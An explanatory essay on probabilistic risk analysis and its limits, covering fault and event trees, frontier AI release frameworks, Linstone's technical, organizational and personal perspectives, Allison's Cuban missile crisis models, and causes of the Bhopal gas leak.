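# Beyond technical risk analysis: organizations and individuals in the assessment of advanced AI

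## What does a technical risk analysis measure?

Technical risk analysis estimates how likely a system is to fail and how much harm would follow. Analysts base these estimates on the failure rates of the system's parts, or on tests. Engineers built up the method for missiles and nuclear reactors. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now use a looser version to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Since the 1970s, critics including the systems analyst Harold Linstone have objected that the method gives too little information about the organizations that build and run a system, or about the individuals who make the decisions.

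### Hazard, risk and expected harm

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (a standards body), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm (*hazard*, 2013). Live wires, toxic gases and vessels under pressure are all hazards. Electropedia defines risk as the probability that harm will occur combined with the severity of that harm (*risk*, 2013). A tank of poison gas is the same hazard in a desert as it is beside a school, but the risk is much greater beside the school. A safeguard is anything that lowers the probability or severity of harm, such as a relief valve, an alarm or a wall around the tank.

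Analysts usually combine probability and severity by multiplying them, and the product is the expected harm. If a leak would injure 50 people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year, the expected harm is 0.05 injuries a year. *Definitions*, a chapter on the vocabulary of risk, traces the idea to a 1711 paper by Abraham de Moivre. Multiplying makes unlike dangers comparable, but it can also equate dangers that many people would not consider equal. Ortwin Renn points out in *Risk analysis* that analysts often treat a source of risk that kills one person every day as equal to one that kills 365 people on a single day each year.

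### Event trees and fault trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this kind of analysis since the 1970s. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what happens if it does? To answer them, analysts name the outcome they want to prevent (for a reactor, damage to the fuel in the core). They list the events that could start a sequence leading to that outcome, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. Then they work out which further failures would have to follow, and add up the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to that outcome.

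Technical risk analysis uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with the first thing that goes wrong and traces the possible outcomes. A fault tree starts with an accident and traces back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Take a chemical tank with three safeguards against a surge in pressure: an alarm that prompts an operator to vent the tank, an automatic shut-off, and a relief valve. Suppose that any one of them is enough to prevent a burst, and that each fails one time in ten. The event tree begins with the surge and splits in two at each safeguard, according to whether it works. That gives eight paths. Only the path on which all three fail ends with a burst tank, and its probability is

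1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000.

With two surges a year, the tank should burst about once in 500 years. If a burst would injure 50 people, the expected harm is 0.1 injuries a year. The same figures imply that at least one safeguard will fail in about 27 of every 100 surges (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271), nearly always without an accident.

To draw the fault tree, the analyst starts from the burst and looks for its immediate causes, one step at a time. A burst happens only if there is a surge and all three safeguards fail, so these events meet at an AND gate, where probabilities multiply. The shut-off fails if its sensor is dead, its valve sticks or its power is out, so these causes meet at an OR gate, where small probabilities roughly add. If their probabilities are 4%, 4% and 2%, the shut-off fails about one time in ten, which is how an analyst might have arrived at that figure.

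Backup components greatly reduce the calculated probability of failure. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), gives the example of three components that each fail one time in a thousand, and calculates that all three fail together one time in a billion. This result holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes no other more likely. A single botched round of maintenance can violate that condition.

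Nuclear firms adopted the fault tree in the 1960s, after engineers had used it in the Minuteman missile program (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Early attempts to estimate the probability of reactor accidents went badly. In the mid-1960s a contractor told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that the chance of a catastrophic accident was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lower figure implies that a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe, on average, before such an accident. The commission declined to rely on the estimate. The first full-scale analysis, WASH-1400, took more than 50 people about three years, and the NRC published it in 1975.

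### People as error rates

The tank example already includes a person, the operator who misses the alarm. According to the NRC, specialists in human reliability analysis estimate the probability of such a mistake from the person's training, the procedures and the conditions at the time. Fault trees typically include errors such as a mechanic leaving a valve shut after a test, a technician miscalibrating an instrument, or an astronaut not responding to a fault. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that analysts generally leave out errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong action rather than omitting a right one. Nobody can list every wrong action a person might take, or assign a probability to each.

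WASH-1400 used human error rates in 1975, so Renn goes too far in claiming, more broadly, that engineers ignore human error because they regard it as incalculable. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the study's fault trees but found, as Bartel reports, that it had not treated human error properly and had understated its uncertainties.

The following March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. WASH-1400 had identified this general type of accident, a small loss of cooling water, as more important than engineers had supposed. But the accident also involved an unauthorized maintenance procedure that had left the backup pumps useless, and operators who ignored temperature alarms. It can be seen as partly a success for the fault tree and partly a failure.

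The people represented in these trees are mostly operators and maintenance workers, and managers are usually absent. A manager's decision to shorten a training course appears, if at all, as a higher error rate for the operator.

### From capability evaluation to release

Developers of a new AI model don't have decades of service records to work from, as engineers do for valves, so they have had to assess risk in other ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the methods they use. Leading developers set out their procedure in a safety framework, a published policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions.

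The chain begins with a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, especially something dangerous. Testers might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or check whether its advice would help a novice make a biological weapon. In the terms above, the result describes a hazard. Ziosi and colleagues stress that it does not amount to a risk, because it does not show who would use the ability, how often, or with what effect. The result can also measure ability poorly. Testers may underrate the model if they give it fewer attempts, weaker tools or less computing time than later users will have, and small changes in a prompt's wording can change the score.

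Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict the model's release or development. Some say they will not release a model that crosses the threshold, or will stop developing it. Others set a series of thresholds, with stricter protection at each one. AI developers set these thresholds themselves, whereas in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Because the thresholds are levels of ability, a developer can report that a model is below them without stating how often it might cause harm.

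Safeguards come next in the analysis. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, try to remove particular knowledge afterwards, and restrict who gets access. Unlike a relief valve, these safeguards have to withstand people who deliberately try to defeat them, so the analysis must now include people as attackers. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers. Even if three filters together let through only one harmful request in a thousand, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

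Some researchers are trying to estimate how a model's abilities could lead to harm. They split an attack into steps, much as in an event tree, and estimate how much easier AI would make each one. In an example from Ziosi and colleagues, a moderately well-funded criminal group uses a model to harvest email addresses, write ransomware and compose convincing messages to small firms. Help at each step raises both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. The people included in this analysis are the criminals and their victims. The method is still new, but it is the closest AI counterpart to a reactor analysis.

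A safety case then brings the evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name and dropped much of the substance. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step among many. AI safety cases, they argue, tend to rest on the developer having found nothing wrong at the end. They also point to a paper on open problems in the field which implies that arguments about organizational culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that more depends on the organization as systems become more capable and opaque. They have no data for this, but it seems the more natural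 assumption.

The last step is the release decision, or deployment decision, in which the developer chooses whether to put a model into use inside or outside the company. In principle, this decision follows from the earlier steps. The developer releases the model if the remaining risk is acceptable, and otherwise adds safeguards and assesses again, or stops. Outsiders know much less about how developers decide on internal use, though companies often use their most advanced systems internally first. Some researchers suspect that companies largely lack formal rules for internal use.

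AI risk analysis has mostly dropped the human error rate. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) look for methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries. They set aside techniques for making people reliable at routine tasks, though they allow that these might matter later. They also judge fault trees and event trees too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, in which economic, political and social factors interact with technical ones. They distinguish misuse and accidents from structural risks, which include competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. The standard vocabulary of risk management also covers the developer's own conduct. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, list ambiguous decision authority alongside poor data as a possible source of risk. But no step in the chain requires anyone to measure that conduct.

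### Technology assessment and the question at issue

The idea that the analysis should include the decision-makers themselves goes back to technology assessment, the study of what a technology may do to society and the environment beyond its intended purpose, early enough for governments to act. The field took shape in the United States in the late 1960s, amid concern over pesticides, car exhaust and supersonic aircraft. The National Academies' *Problems and Pitfalls*, a chapter of a 1969 report written for Congress, attributed part of the difficulty of foreseeing such effects to limited imagination. The country had four automobiles in 1895 and some 80 million in 1968, and few people in 1895 could have pictured what that many engines would do to city air. The chapter also blamed weak methods of analysis, thin scientific understanding and missing data. It described a separate set of obstacles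 as institutional. It argued that those who steer a technology tend to use criteria that give too little weight to harm suffered by others, and that the setting in which they decide is more often at fault than the choice of who decides. Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995. Linstone's criticism of purely technical analysis developed within this field.

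People disagree about whether causes of this kind need their own analysis. One view is that they don't, because technical analysis covers what matters and only needs to be improved. On this view, an organization can do harm only through something such as a valve nobody serviced, a test nobody finished or a filter somebody switched off. Each of these has a place in a tree, so analysts who measure them better also account for the organization. The history of reactor analysis gives this view some support, since researchers after 1978 worked on the gaps the Lewis panel had named, including human error.

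On the other view, technical analysis leaves out organizational causes. An executive who wants to launch before a rival may shorten the testing, raise the threshold and discourage an engineer from objecting, all without any component failing. Renn adds that an analysis can favor the priorities of the organization that sponsors it, which can bias it before anyone calculates anything. Better numbers would be enough if organizational causes only changed the numbers already in the tree, but not if they also determine which branches the analysts draw and whether anyone acts on the result.

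## How does the multiple-perspectives method work?

Linstone's remedy was to supplement the technical analysis with two other kinds of account, one presenting the problem as an organization involved in it sees it and the other as a particular individual sees it. He developed the method in the late 1970s, drawing on two books from 1971, one by the political scientist Graham Allison about the Cuban missile crisis and the other by the systems theorist C. West Churchman about ways of acquiring knowledge.

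Linstone had practiced the method he criticized, systems analysis, which means modeling a whole system, usually mathematically, to choose the best design or policy. He worked in American industry from 1947 to 1970, and in the 1960s he analyzed what the armed forces needed. Engineers first used systems analysis for telephone and radar systems, and others extended it to companies, cities and the world economy. In *Multiple Perspectives*, Linstone (1989) recalls a prediction in a 1967 *Fortune* article that systems analysis would become a recognized American characteristic within ten years, but by the 1980s companies were cutting their planning staffs.

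He had also seen that senior executives did not make decisions the way analysts assumed. In his example, an executive considering a new line of business has a detailed cost-benefit analysis from the technical staff. The executive also asks his department heads whether they would support the move, talks it over on the golf course with a friend who runs another company, and consults his own experience. He then decides without any formula for combining the analysis with these other inputs.

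### Allison's three models

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. In *Essence of Decision*, Allison explained these events three times, starting from different assumptions each time.

In Model I, the rational actor model, the analyst treats a government as one person who has a goal, compares the options, and picks the best. Kennedy's advisers considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missiles alone, and a blockade. On this model, the blockade made sense because it stopped further shipments and showed American firmness.

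In Model II, organizational process, what looks like a government's choice is the output of large organizations following their routines. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) reviews Allison's evidence for this. The Air Force had a plan for a massive bombardment to accompany an invasion but none for a small strike on missile sites, so its officers talked about some 500 sorties when there were only about 40 known sites. They had also classified the missiles as mobile, so their commander would not guarantee that a small strike would destroy them all. By the time civilian experts found that the missiles were not mobile, Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

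Model III is governmental politics, in which policy results from bargaining among officials with different interests and amounts of power. For example, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force argued over which should fly the spy planes over Cuba. Allison held that this dispute delayed the discovery of the missiles and so affected which responses were still possible.

In a 1985 article, also titled *Multiple Perspectives*, Linstone credited Allison with first suggesting the concept. But Linstone's three perspectives do not match Allison's three models one for one. Model I treats the government under study as rational, whereas the technical perspective (T) describes how the analyst works, through data and models, so an analyst can build a technical model of an irrational organization. The organizational perspective (O) covers the routines of Model II and most of the bargaining of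 Model III. The personal perspective (P) treats individuals separately, while in Model III they appear mainly as players in the bargaining. Allison was also explaining a past event, whereas Linstone wanted to help people with future decisions.

### Churchman's inquiring systems

Churchman's *The Design of Inquiring Systems* gave Linstone a reason to combine perspectives that work so differently. The book describes several ways of producing knowledge, each named after a philosopher. A Lockean inquirer collects observations, and a Leibnizian one derives conclusions from a formal model. A Kantian inquirer uses both models and observations, and may try several models on the same problem. A Hegelian one sets two opposed accounts against each other. A Singerian inquirer, named after the American pragmatist E. A. Singer, uses any of these methods as the purpose requires.

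A reactor analysis already uses more than one inquiring system. Counting valve failures is Lockean, and using the counts in a fault tree is Leibnizian. A risk analyst would not normally take the Hegelian approach of having a plant manager and a union official argue over the same maintenance records. Linstone regards the technical, organizational and personal perspectives (T, O and P) together as a Singerian system, so the analyst may use a calculation for one part of a problem and an argument between opponents for another.

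Linstone began teaching the approach in a graduate seminar at the University of Washington in 1977, and received a first grant for it from the National Science Foundation in 1978. The foundation was then funding research on how to carry out technology assessments, under a program led by Joe Coates. Porter, in *Technology assessment*, treats that program as the source of the field's basic model. Linstone also continued to work on technical tools. In *The Use of Structural Modeling for Technology Assessment*, Linstone, Lendaris and colleagues (1979) identified about 100 modeling techniques that an assessor might use and tested seven in detail.

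### Three ways of looking at one problem

The table condenses Linstone's comparison of the perspectives.

| | Technical (T) | Organizational (O) | Personal (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Solving the problem | Taking action and keeping things stable | Power, influence and prestige |
| Mode of inquiry | Data, models and analysis | Consensus, or argument between opposing sides | Intuition, learning and experience |
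| Ethical basis | Rationality | Justice and fairness | Morality |
| Time horizon | Long | Medium | Usually short |
| Communication | Reports and briefings | One language for insiders, another for the public | Depends heavily on personality |

The ethical row needs interpretation, because Linstone gives only a word or two for each entry. Suppose a second relief valve for the chemical tank would cost more than the injuries it would be expected to prevent. An analyst might reject it on technical grounds. A town council might ask whether it is fair to leave the neighbors at risk to save the company money. The engineer who has to sign the safety certificate might feel that signing it would be wrong.

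The course notes *Multiple Perspectives as described by Linstone* equate a short time horizon with a high discount rate, the rate at which someone marks down future costs and benefits. At 2% a year, a loss of $1 million thirty years from now counts as about $552,000 today. At 10%, it counts as about $57,000. People with different time horizons can therefore agree on the size and date of a loss and still disagree about whether it is worth preventing. Linstone compares heavy discounting to looking through the wrong end of a telescope, which makes distant crises look smaller than they are.

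An analyst taking the technical perspective searches for the best solution. Organizations more often stop at the first acceptable one (satisficing) and prefer small changes to large ones. Individuals can handle only a few alternatives at once and tend to filter out information that conflicts with what they already believe.

Each perspective is a way of looking that can be applied to any subject. Linstone gives the example of two writers on organizations. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, modeled companies as flows of materials and money, while Machiavelli wrote about how to control people, and each noticed things that the other's approach would miss. Similarly, an analyst who estimates that an operator misses an alarm one time in ten is taking a technical perspective on a person. When an operator explains that they stopped trusting the alarm after months of false warnings, they are giving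 a personal perspective on a machine. Adding more people to a fault tree therefore does not add a personal perspective, even if their error rates are accurate.

### How risk looks from each perspective

Linstone and B. Bowonder drew up a separate comparison for risk when they studied the Bhopal gas leak. From the technical perspective, a single definition of risk applies to everyone. Analysts calculate probabilities and expected harm, draw fault trees and put a money value on lives. Linstone also lists some of the engineers' failings under this perspective, such as intolerance of any view of risk they consider unscientific and failure to understand what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents. These accidents arise in complex systems from very improbable combinations of technical and human errors.

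Inside an organization, people ask whether a precaution fits the standard procedures, what it will cost, whether it threatens a product, and who will be blamed if something goes wrong. They may spread responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable, ignore warnings, or stonewall the press. Individuals have their own fears, drawn from experience and from images such as Hiroshima or cancer. They also consider how soon the harm would come, whether they might lose their jobs, and whether they will look timid to their colleagues.

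Suppose the tank's operators could shut it down for a week to fit a better relief valve, which would fail one time in a hundred instead of one in ten. The engineer calculates that this would reduce the frequency of a burst from once in 500 years to once in 5,000. The plant's managers think about losing a week of production and the awkwardness of admitting to head office that the old valve was inadequate. The shift supervisor has never seen a tank burst, but remembers what happened to the last person who stopped the line. The old valve may therefore stay in place even though nobody disputes the engineer's figures.

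Linstone's list for organizations mixes risks to the organization, such as blame, bad publicity and lost sales, with behavior that increases the risk to everyone else, such as ignoring warnings and diffusing responsibility. The two are better kept separate. The risks to the organization often explain the behavior, but only the behavior belongs in an estimate of how many people the tank might injure.

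Personal views of risk can also be wrong. Linstone cites survey research from about 1981 in which the typical person rated the risk of car accidents as equal to that of nuclear power, although cars killed more than 500 times as many people a year. People also thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes, when strokes killed 85% more. An analyst should not use such beliefs as probabilities, but they are still evidence about what people will do, including which safeguards they will demand and which they will switch off.

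### Linstone's guidelines

Linstone offers no step-by-step procedure, but he gives advice on each part of the work, starting with the team. An engineer, an economist and a computer systems analyst come from different fields, but all three were trained in the technical perspective. He expects such a team to spend 90% of its time on T, where it feels comfortable, and 10% on O and P together. He suggests an engineer, a lawyer and a businessman as a better mix.

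The team then has to choose whose perspectives to include, because there are too many to cover. Every organization that affects the problem or is affected by it has its own, and so does every department inside a company. The organization chart is only a partial guide, because some of the people who matter most to a decision don't appear on it. Linstone advises looking for individuals who might step outside their official roles and change the outcome. He considers personal perspectives the hardest to obtain.

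Most of the material for O and P comes from interviews. The interviewer should listen for asides and for what people avoid saying, which a fixed questionnaire would miss. Linstone also rules out replacing interviews with Delphi, a method of polling experts in several rounds. In a 1985–1987 project on farming in Shaanxi Province, China, his team found that people readily understood questions about organizations and their power struggles. They gave vague answers to questions about individuals, so the interviewers kept pressing for specific examples and anecdotes.

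The next step is cross-cueing, Linstone's word for when something learned from one perspective changes how the analyst reads another. The Chinese project produced what he calls a "responsibility merry-go-round", in which officials blamed individuals, farmers blamed the scientists and engineers for impractical schemes, and the analysts blamed rigid organizations. Someone who had interviewed only the officials would have thought the farmers were the problem. With all three accounts, the analyst can check the complaints against each other and ask, for example, whether a farmer who rejected a scheme was being stubborn or had noticed that it would not work.

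His military work gives an example closer to safety. A technical list of what the armed forces needed included unglamorous items such as better training, maintenance procedures and communications equipment. When the analysts also considered what the services and their suppliers wanted, prestigious aircraft, ships and space systems took priority. Officers had their careers to consider too, since "you don't get three stars running a $30,000 program." Comparing these organizational and personal interests with the technical list shows which items, such as maintenance, are likely to go without a sponsor, however useful they are.

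Finally, the team presents its results to the decision-maker. Linstone compares the decision-maker to a jury, which hears the witnesses and then the summings-up by the prosecution and the defense. The jury may accept one side's version or put together its own. He recommends showing the decision-maker the separate perspectives, possibly with the team's attempt to combine them. A technical report suits the T perspective, but most people find a story more persuasive than data.

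Linstone claims the multiple-perspectives method helps most after a decision has been made. He divides managing a problem into finding possible courses of action, choosing one, and carrying it out. Technical analysis helps most with finding the options and least with carrying one out, which depends on what people and organizations will do.

### Three funded assessments

The National Science Foundation sponsored three technology assessments in which researchers used the method. Linstone gives a few findings from each.

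For electronic funds transfer (1975–1980), the technical finding was that American banks used obsolete technology. Combining the technical and organizational perspectives showed that the technology and its management were badly matched. The organizational finding was that a commission's votes resulted from complicated compromises between vested interests, and such votes are hard to reopen even when new information arrives. The personal finding was that computer crime was likely to grow.

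The second assessment dealt with guayule, a desert shrub that yields natural rubber. Tests showed that its rubber could satisfactorily replace rubber from the usual tree, hevea, in car and aircraft tires. From the organizational perspective, the researchers noted that the Department of Agriculture had not pursued guayule aggressively, while the Department of Defense and the Federal Emergency Management Agency showed more interest. From the personal perspective, they found that each participant thought the others had a distorted view of the situation. As a result, people formed alliances within their own sectors and seldom across them.

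The third assessment covered treating waste on the site where it is produced. Linstone reports no technical finding for it. The organizational finding was that engineering schools and federal policies favored centralized systems. The personal finding was that people expect to flush waste away and forget it, and that homeowners dislike the maintenance an on-site system requires.

Guayule is the best example of the method's value. The tire tests alone make the crop look promising, and the other findings help explain why good test results might not be enough to bring it to market. The waste findings are also useful, because a system that reluctant owners must maintain will probably work worse than its designers expect. But a competent technical team could have found that out with a survey and accounted for it with a higher failure rate.

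The personal findings are the weakest. Linstone defines P as the view of a particular individual, but none of these findings is one person's view. The growth of computer crime is a forecast, mutual distrust is a relationship between groups, and the attitude to flushing is common to a whole society. The examples show analysts usefully paying attention to human behavior, but give little support to the claim that there are exactly three perspectives, each with its own kind of insight.

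### What Allison's critics found

Critics of Allison raised problems that also apply to Linstone. Krasner called the bureaucratic account of foreign policy misleading and dangerous, because it hides how much power a President has and gives leaders an excuse for their failures. A President appoints the heads of departments, decides whose advice to hear, and can dismiss people who disagree. Kennedy's advisers also didn't reliably argue for their own departments. The Secretary of Defense, for example, at first called for diplomacy while the military urged force. Krasner also reexamined the ten-day delay between the approval of a flight over western Cuba and the flight itself. He attributed only five of the days to bureaucratic squabbling, and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. In his view, the most important choice was to rule out diplomacy and inaction, and Kennedy made it because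 of his own values, so another President might have chosen differently.

This criticism applies only partly to Linstone's method, because analysts examine the leader's values separately, under the personal perspective (P). But after an accident, a company could still use an organizational analysis to blame its culture rather than any particular person. Analysts can guard against this by asking who had the authority to change each organizational cause they name.

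Krasner found Allison more convincing about how the government carried out its decisions. Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull the blockade in from 800 miles to 500, but Allison suggests the ships did not move. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew of any contact with Soviet vessels. This fits Linstone's view that organizational knowledge matters most once someone has to carry out a decision.

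Twenty years later, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of all three models in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and argued that Allison made Model I too simple to have a fair chance. His rational actor seems to have one main goal, face no uncertainty, make a single choice, and ignore how an opponent will respond. They describe a game in which the Soviet Union wants to install missiles only if the United States inspects casually, while the United States wants to inspect closely only if there are missiles to find. Each side has to be unpredictable, because the other would exploit any fixed choice. A government in that position might look confused even if its bureaucracy is working well.

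Linstone's technical perspective is open to the same complaint. He associates it with a belief in one best solution, simple relationships between a few variables, and the objectivity of the analyst. But good analysts can model uncertainty, operator error and intelligent attackers, so some of what he credits to the organizational and personal perspectives might come from better technical analysis. He would answer that these improvements still rely on data and models, which cannot show whether the analyst chose the right variables. That is true, but it doesn't follow that interviews would help analysts choose better ones.

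On Model II, Bendor and Hammond dispute the idea that organizations with simple routines behave in simple, predictable ways. They take the rule that each new value equals 3.7 times the old value times one minus the old value:

x(next) = 3.7 · x · (1 − x).

Starting from 0.4, this gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and so on, which looks random. So someone who knows an organization's procedures may still be unable to predict what it will do.

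They add that organizations can be more reliable than their members. When the US Navy was developing the Polaris missile, it had several teams work separately on the same key component. If each of *n* teams succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With four teams that each have a 50% chance, this is 94%. As with backup safeguards, the formula holds only if the failures are independent. Linstone's account of organizations and risk is mostly about blame, inertia and ignored warnings, with little about how organizations catch mistakes. An analyst who looks only for these faults will find them in safe companies too.

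Bendor and Hammond call Model III an "analytical kitchen sink" because it includes so many variables that nobody can tell which matter. It also overlaps with Model II, since both can describe several decision-makers with conflicting goals, limited information and limited reasoning ability. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein argues that Allison and Philip Zelikow's 1999 revised edition left some of the conceptual problems unresolved. Linstone's scheme is broader still, since it allows any number of organizations and people, and its categories also overlap. Linstone himself notes that a manager's personal vision can become the organization's perspective once others share it.

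Linstone does not present the scheme as a model that explains events. This is a reasonable defense when the scheme is used to prepare a decision, because considering one factor too many usually does less harm than missing one that matters. The defense is weaker when an analyst uses the scheme to explain an accident. Almost any accident will involve some organizational factor, and to call that factor a cause, the analyst has to show that the accident would have been less likely without it.

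Bendor and Hammond point out that people who disagree may want different things, or may want the same thing but hold different beliefs about how to get it. Kennedy's advisers could have argued fiercely over the air strike because they disagreed about what it would do. This matters in interviews because an analyst who expects self-interest may misread a dispute between an engineer and a manager who both want a safe plant but disagree about how reliable a valve is.

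### Weights, witnesses and validation

Suppose a plant can close for repairs or keep running under closer watch, and someone scores both options out of ten. Closing scores 8 on the technical perspective, 3 on the organizational and 5 on the personal. Running scores 5, 7 and 5. Closing wins by 6.2 to 5.6 if the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, but running wins by 6.0 to 5.2 if they are 40%, 50% and 10%. Whoever sets the weights can therefore change the result, and Linstone provides no rule for setting them.

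He replies that no correct weights exist, for a jury or for an executive, and he would not reduce the perspectives to scores. This is persuasive as a description of how people decide, but the comparison with a jury demands more than he acknowledges. Courts have rules about what counts as evidence and how strong the proof must be. Each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses, and jurors are supposed to have no stake in the verdict. An executive deciding whether to close a plant usually has a large stake in the decision. Without similar protections, the method could let executives give the most weight to whatever supports the choice they already prefer.

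The choice of perspectives raises a similar difficulty. Linstone accepts that nobody can prove a set of perspectives to be the right one, just as an executive cannot prove that he listened to the right people. Even the number of types is a matter of judgment, and Linstone mentions a possible fourth, for religion and mythology, in *The Multiple Perspective Approach*. Technical analysts also use judgment when they decide which branches to draw in a fault tree, but critics can look at the tree and point to a missing branch. A team using Linstone's method could make its choices open to similar criticism by publishing a list of the people and organizations it left out, with its reasons. That would matter most when the company under study is paying for the work.

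Linstone's boldest reply is that "we cannot expect scientific validation" of the approach, meaning a check of its results against what actually happens. Elsewhere he writes that replication and validation are not meaningful in this context. He argues that hypotheses are tested within a perspective, so the tests cannot establish that the perspective itself was adequate. He is right that no experiment could prove a set of perspectives complete, and the same is true of the branches of a fault tree. But many individual findings are easy to check. For example, researchers could survey homeowners about maintenance or look up what the Department of Agriculture spent on guayule. Linstone also says that analysts have applied the approach successfully to many complex systems, but it is hard to see what "successfully" means if nothing could count as a failure.

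Researchers could also test the method as a whole by giving the same case to a technical team and a mixed team before anyone knows the outcome. Both teams would write down their warnings, and the researchers would later count the hits, misses and false alarms. The Bhopal study offers weaker evidence than such a test would, because Bowonder and Linstone already knew the outcome.

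## What did the method find at Bhopal?

Linstone's main example of an accident is the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, in December 1984. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide held a 50.9% stake. Bowonder and Linstone studied the leak from all three perspectives in 1987, and Linstone summarized their findings in 1989. Others have analyzed the leak with fault trees, by stakeholder, and as a case of sabotage, so the method can be compared with other approaches.

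### The night of 2–3 December 1984

The plant used methyl isocyanate (MIC) to make the pesticide Sevin. MIC boils at 39°C, its vapor is highly toxic and heavier than air, and it reacts with water to release a great deal of heat. *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) reconstructs the night of the accident hour by hour. The underground Tank 610 held 40 to 50 tonnes of MIC. During the evening, a worker began washing out pipes connected to it. The procedure required a slip blind, a metal sheet that seals off the rest of the system, but nobody had inserted one. In the usual account, water backed up through leaking or open valves into the tank.

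At 11 p.m., when the night shift came on, the gauge for tank 610 showed a pressure of 10 pounds per square inch (psi), well above the recommended 2 to 3. The supervisor and the control-room operator assumed the instruments were faulty. Peterson (2008), in *Bhopal Plant Disaster*, gives the reading as 25 psi but agrees that it alarmed nobody. Half an hour later, workers felt their eyes sting and went to look for a leak. One of them reported a steady drip at 11:45, and the supervisor decided to deal with it after the tea break. By 12:40 a.m. the pressure was close to 40 psi and the temperature had passed the top of the gauge's scale. Minutes later the concrete around the tank cracked, and gas poured from a vent 33 meters above the ground for about two hours.

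The plant had several safeguards against such a leak. The table combines details from Ayres and Rohatgi and from *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), a special issue of Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineers' journal.

| Safeguard | State that night | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration of the tanks | Off since June, with the coolant gone | Slowed the reaction |
| Spare tank | Almost empty, but its gauge read about 20% full, so nobody opened the valve | Taken some of the liquid |
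| Scrubber, which neutralizes gas with caustic soda | Idle | Neutralized part of the gas |
| Flare, which burns gas off | Out of use, with a section of pipe missing | Handled a small leak, but possibly exploded in a large one |
| Water sprays | Available, but reached only 12 to 15 meters | Nothing at the height of the vent |
| Public siren | Sounded at 12:50 for five minutes, then not until 2:30 | Warned the neighbors earlier |

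Ayres and Rohatgi give two different capacities for the scrubber, 86 kilograms an hour and about eight tonnes an hour. Estimates of the release range from 28 to about 45 tonnes, or at least 14 tonnes an hour, so the gas would have overwhelmed the scrubber at either capacity.

Counts of the dead depend on the period they cover and on who made them. Ayres and Rohatgi report at least 1,750 deaths and probably as many as 2,500. Shrivastava, in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis*, reports more than 2,000 deaths by the next morning and another 1,500 in the following months. According to Peterson, officials put the immediate deaths at about 2,000 and local activists at 10,000, while a list that the state government gave the Supreme Court in 1990 had 3,818 names. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, cites an Amnesty International figure of up to 8,000 for the immediate aftermath. The highest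 official count, 15,248 killed and 554,895 injured, comes from a 2006 Indian government affidavit cited in Loss Prevention Bulletin. No count can be exact, because families buried or cremated many of the dead before anyone registered them.

### Causes in the plant

Bowonder and Linstone classified the causes from the technical perspective. Linstone's summary does not list the classes, but Ayres and Rohatgi sorted the causes into faults of design, management and operation. Their design faults included the lack of an automatic alarm for sudden pressure rises, and tanks that were too large for the scrubber. Their management faults included the decision to run the unit while both the scrubber and the flare were out of service. They also counted the missing slip blind as a management fault because it might reflect poor training or sloppy procedures, though another analyst could have called it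 an operator's error.

The scrubber, flare and sprays could not have contained the leak once the reaction had run away, even if they had been in perfect repair. Refrigeration mattered more, because one of MIC's reactions runs up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. Cold storage would have given the crew more time. The amount of MIC in the tank also mattered, since a smaller stock could not have produced so large a cloud.

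### Causes in the company and the government

Linstone's two organizational findings are that the company had not shared enough information about how toxic MIC was or how to treat people exposed to it, and that it stonewalled after the disaster. He adds that its financial priorities affected whether anyone corrected the faults a safety audit had found.

The plant lost money after 1981, as Indian farmers turned to cheaper pesticides. According to Peterson, the company cut each shift in the MIC unit from three supervisors and 12 workers to one supervisor and six workers. Maintenance staff were supposed to insert slip blinds, but Loss Prevention Bulletin notes that the cuts had left none of them on the shift. Managers apparently turned off the refrigeration to save electricity. The effort to save money had therefore weakened several safeguards.

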